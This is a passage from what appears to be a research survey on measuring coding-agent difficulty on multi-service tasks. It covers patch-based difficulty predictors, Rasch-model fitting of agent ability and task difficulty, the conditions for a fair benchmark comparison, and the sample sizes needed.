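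The predictor scored 0.863 with all 54 properties, 0.846 with only those of the patch, 0.839 with only those of the repository, and 0.599 with only those of the request's wording. The most important properties were the number of deleted lines, the number of separate blocks of edits, and the distance between blocks in the same file. Wording mattered more for tasks of average difficulty. In 70.3% of those tasks, at least one property of the request was among the five strongest influences on the prediction.

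The importance of repository size is less certain than that of the patch. Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task, not by repository, and had about 29 tasks per repository, so most repositories in the test data probably also appeared in the training data. A repository's exact number of files and folders nearly identifies it, so the predictor may have learned which repositories the agent usually fails in, whatever the reason. Testing on repositories absent from the training data would show how much of the 0.839 comes from size.

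A change across services usually involves several separate blocks of edits, so from these results we would expect a low pass rate even if the service boundary added no difficulty. Researchers could test whether it does by training such a predictor on single-repository tasks, then comparing its predictions for WideSWE or CrossSWE with the same agent's results there. If the agent did clearly worse than predicted, the boundary would be a plausible cause. If it did about as well as predicted, the size and fragmentation of the changes would be enough to explain the low scores.

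Shayanfar and colleagues looked at more agents and more benchmarks. They profiled 2,487 Python tasks from five single-repository benchmarks, two of bug fixes and three of features. Three Claude models ran in Claude Code and three Qwen models in Qwen Code, for 14,922 runs in total. The profile has seven indicators on three axes:

- **Spread:** the entropy and radius described above.
- **Novelty:** added lines as a share of all added and deleted lines.
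- **Centrality:** how many modules import the affected code, how many it imports, how often recent commits touched it, and how large and complex it is.

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three axes, even the pair that mostly cont
 bug fixes. No single-codebase benchmark is therefore typical enough to compare multi-service tasks with.

All seven indicators were associated with success for all six models. The associations ranged in strength from 0.14 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and entropy had the strongest association for every model. Changes in solved tasks tended to be less evenly spread and to affect code that was less central.

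However, this analysis pooled all five benchmarks, and FEA-Bench supplied 1,401 of the 2,487 tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of single-file fixes, which have an entropy of 0, and its tasks may be easier for other reasons. Some of entropy's apparent effect could therefore come from differences between benchmarks. Shayanfar and colleagues also note that their profile leaves out interactions between running programs and that changes spanning several repositories may look different. In both studies, the best predictors describe the size and shape of a code change, and neither study tested a boundary between services.

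### Fitting difficulty from results

A task's difficulty can also come directly from the record of which agents solved it. The simplest way to do this is the Rasch model, which test designers use to score exams. It gives each agent one number for ability and each task one for difficulty. The chance of success depends only on the difference:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

An agent succeeds 50% of the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. We estimate abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best match the observed successes and failures. Only the differences between these values affect the predicted success rates, so we can set any one task's difficulty to zero.

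*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to coding agents in two ways. It treats an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the language model and one for the harness. It also predicts the difficulty of new tasks from the request, the repository, the tests and the reference solution. The data came from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, which tests agents on speeding up programs.

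The method was tested by hiding some of the results and predicting them. The simple guess in the table below uses average success rates, and the upper limit comes from a Rasch model that had access to the hidden results. All figures are AUC.

| What they hid | Simple guess | Their prediction | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks in a benchmark | 0.66–0.73 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Some pairings of model and harness | 0.84–0.85 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.94–0.95 |
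| A whole benchmark | 0.57–0.64 | 0.70–0.74 | 0.91 |

Predictions for new pairings of a known model and a known harness were almost as good as the upper limit. This supports adding the model's ability to the harness's, although other studies have found that particular models do unusually well or badly in particular harnesses. Ge and colleagues also expect the additive assumption to hold less well as companies train models together with their own harnesses.

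Predictions for an entirely new benchmark were much weaker. All four benchmarks involve code or a command line, so results on a benchmark of live incidents would probably be even harder to predict. Researchers will therefore need to run agents on multi-service tasks to find out how difficult those tasks are.

### Two kinds of task on one scale

Suppose three agents each attempt one single-codebase task and one multi-service task many times, in the same harness, with these invented results:

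| Agent | Single-codebase task | Multi-service task | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 27% | 46 | 2 |
| B | 88% | 50% | 38 | 2 |
| C | 95% | 73% | 22 | 2 |

We set the difficulty of the single-codebase task to 0. Agent A passes it 73% of the time, so its ability is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. A passes the multi-service task 27% of the time, so its log-odds on that task are ln(0.27 / 0.73), or about −1. Log-odds equal ability minus difficulty, so the multi-service task has a difficulty of about 2. The results for B and C, whose abilities are 2 and 3, also give a difficulty of 2.

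On the same tasks, the gap shrinks from 46 percentage points for the weakest agent to 22 for the strongest. A benchmark that reports only the drop in points could therefore make it seem that better models have less trouble with service boundaries, when they are only more capable overall.

The calculation works because the same agents attempted both tasks. Suppose instead that one agent attempted only the single-codebase task and passed 73% of the time, while another attempted only the multi-service task and passed 27% of the time. The second task could be two units harder, or the second agent could be two units weaker, and more runs of the same kind would never show which.

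Changing the harness between the two tasks causes a similar problem. Ge and colleagues' approach can separate the harness's effect from task difficulty only if at least one model runs in both harnesses on the same tasks.

Current published scores fall far short of these requirements. Three models have scores on both the repaired SWE-Bench Pro and WideSWE in Claude Code. If the two benchmarks differed only in difficulty, the drop in log-odds from one to the other should be about the same for all three models. The drop is 3.8 for GPT-5.6-sol, 5.0 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 5.7 for Claude Opus 5.

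This calculation is rough because the tasks within each benchmark vary in difficulty and the scores don't all come from the same harness. The Pro scores are also close to 100%, where a few tasks make a large difference. If Opus 5 had failed 0.3% of the Pro tasks instead of 0.6%, its drop would be 0.7 larger.

Differences like these can also arise because agents have more than one kind of ability. In the Rasch model, a better agent has a higher chance of success on every task, so the model can't reproduce a true reversal, such as the one GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash seemed to show between SWE-bench Verified and FDE-Bench. Under reading (b), the boundary between services adds difficulty, so multi-service tasks should move up the difficulty scale by a similar amount for all agents. Under reading (c), single-codebase scores are a poor guide to multi-service work, so a model that gives each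 agent a second ability for such work should predict hidden results better than one with a single ability.

Fitted difficulty doesn't show why a task is hard, but researchers can combine it with the measures above:

difficulty = c + w₁ log(files) + w₂ log(lines) + w₃ × boundary

Boundary is 1 if the required change involves both sides of a connection between services and 0 otherwise. The weight w₃ estimates how much harder these multi-service tasks are than other tasks with patches of the same size. If w₃ were 0.5, an agent that passed 50% of the ordinary tasks would pass about 38% of the multi-service tasks of similar size. The estimate could be misleading if multi-service tasks also had vaguer requests or more fragile environments.

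### Conditions for a fair comparison

The most direct comparison would keep the models, harness, budget, test strictness and size of the changes the same, and vary only the boundary between services.

Test strictness can matter as much as size. In BackendForge, extra tests roughly halved GPT-5.5's pass rate. But the number of tests is a poor guide to their strictness. WideSWE's 120 tasks have 2,815 fail-to-pass and 22,139 pass-to-pass tests, an average of about 208 per task. For the best configuration, 91% of the repositories with pass-to-pass tests passed all of them, while only 66% passed all of their fail-to-pass tests. Most of this strictness therefore comes from the tests of new behaviour, not from the far more numerous checks on existing features.

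The table shows whether each comparison from earlier sections meets the five conditions. "Partly" means the same grading rules apply to different tests, or the limits are similar but not identical. "No" also covers conditions that the published comparison does not establish. For diagnosis and repair benchmarks, the last column refers to the faults instead of the size of a code change.

| Comparison | Models | Harness | Budget | Tests | Size of change |
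|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossSWE against DeepSWE | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| WideSWE against the repaired SWE-Bench Pro | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| CrossSWE: both repositories or one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| WideSWE: joint or separate runs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ABC-Bench: with or without a ready-made runtime | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| FullStack-Bench: with or without the log check | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
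| FDE-Bench: images, Compose or Kubernetes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| APEX-SWE: one service or several | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Cloud-OpsBench: 11 or 41 services | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| SREGym: without or with noise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident-Arena: one cause or several | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

SREGym meets all five conditions, but it varies the background noise, not the number of services. Among the comparisons that involve a boundary, WideSWE's paired experiment comes closest to meeting them. It fails the budget condition because the separate runs had a full allowance for each repository. It also varies what the agent can see in one run, not whether the programs communicate over a network. None of the 11 comparisons gives agents the same change both within a single program and across two services.

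Such an experiment would also have to be larger than most of these benchmarks. In WideSWE, joint and separate runs had different outcomes on 20 of the 89 tasks. If the one-program and two-service versions of a task had different outcomes just as often, researchers would need about 175 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. With 89 pairs, they could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. Without matching, and with pass rates near 50%, they would need about 390 tasks of each kind to detect a ten-point difference, more than twice as many as CrossSWE has in total.
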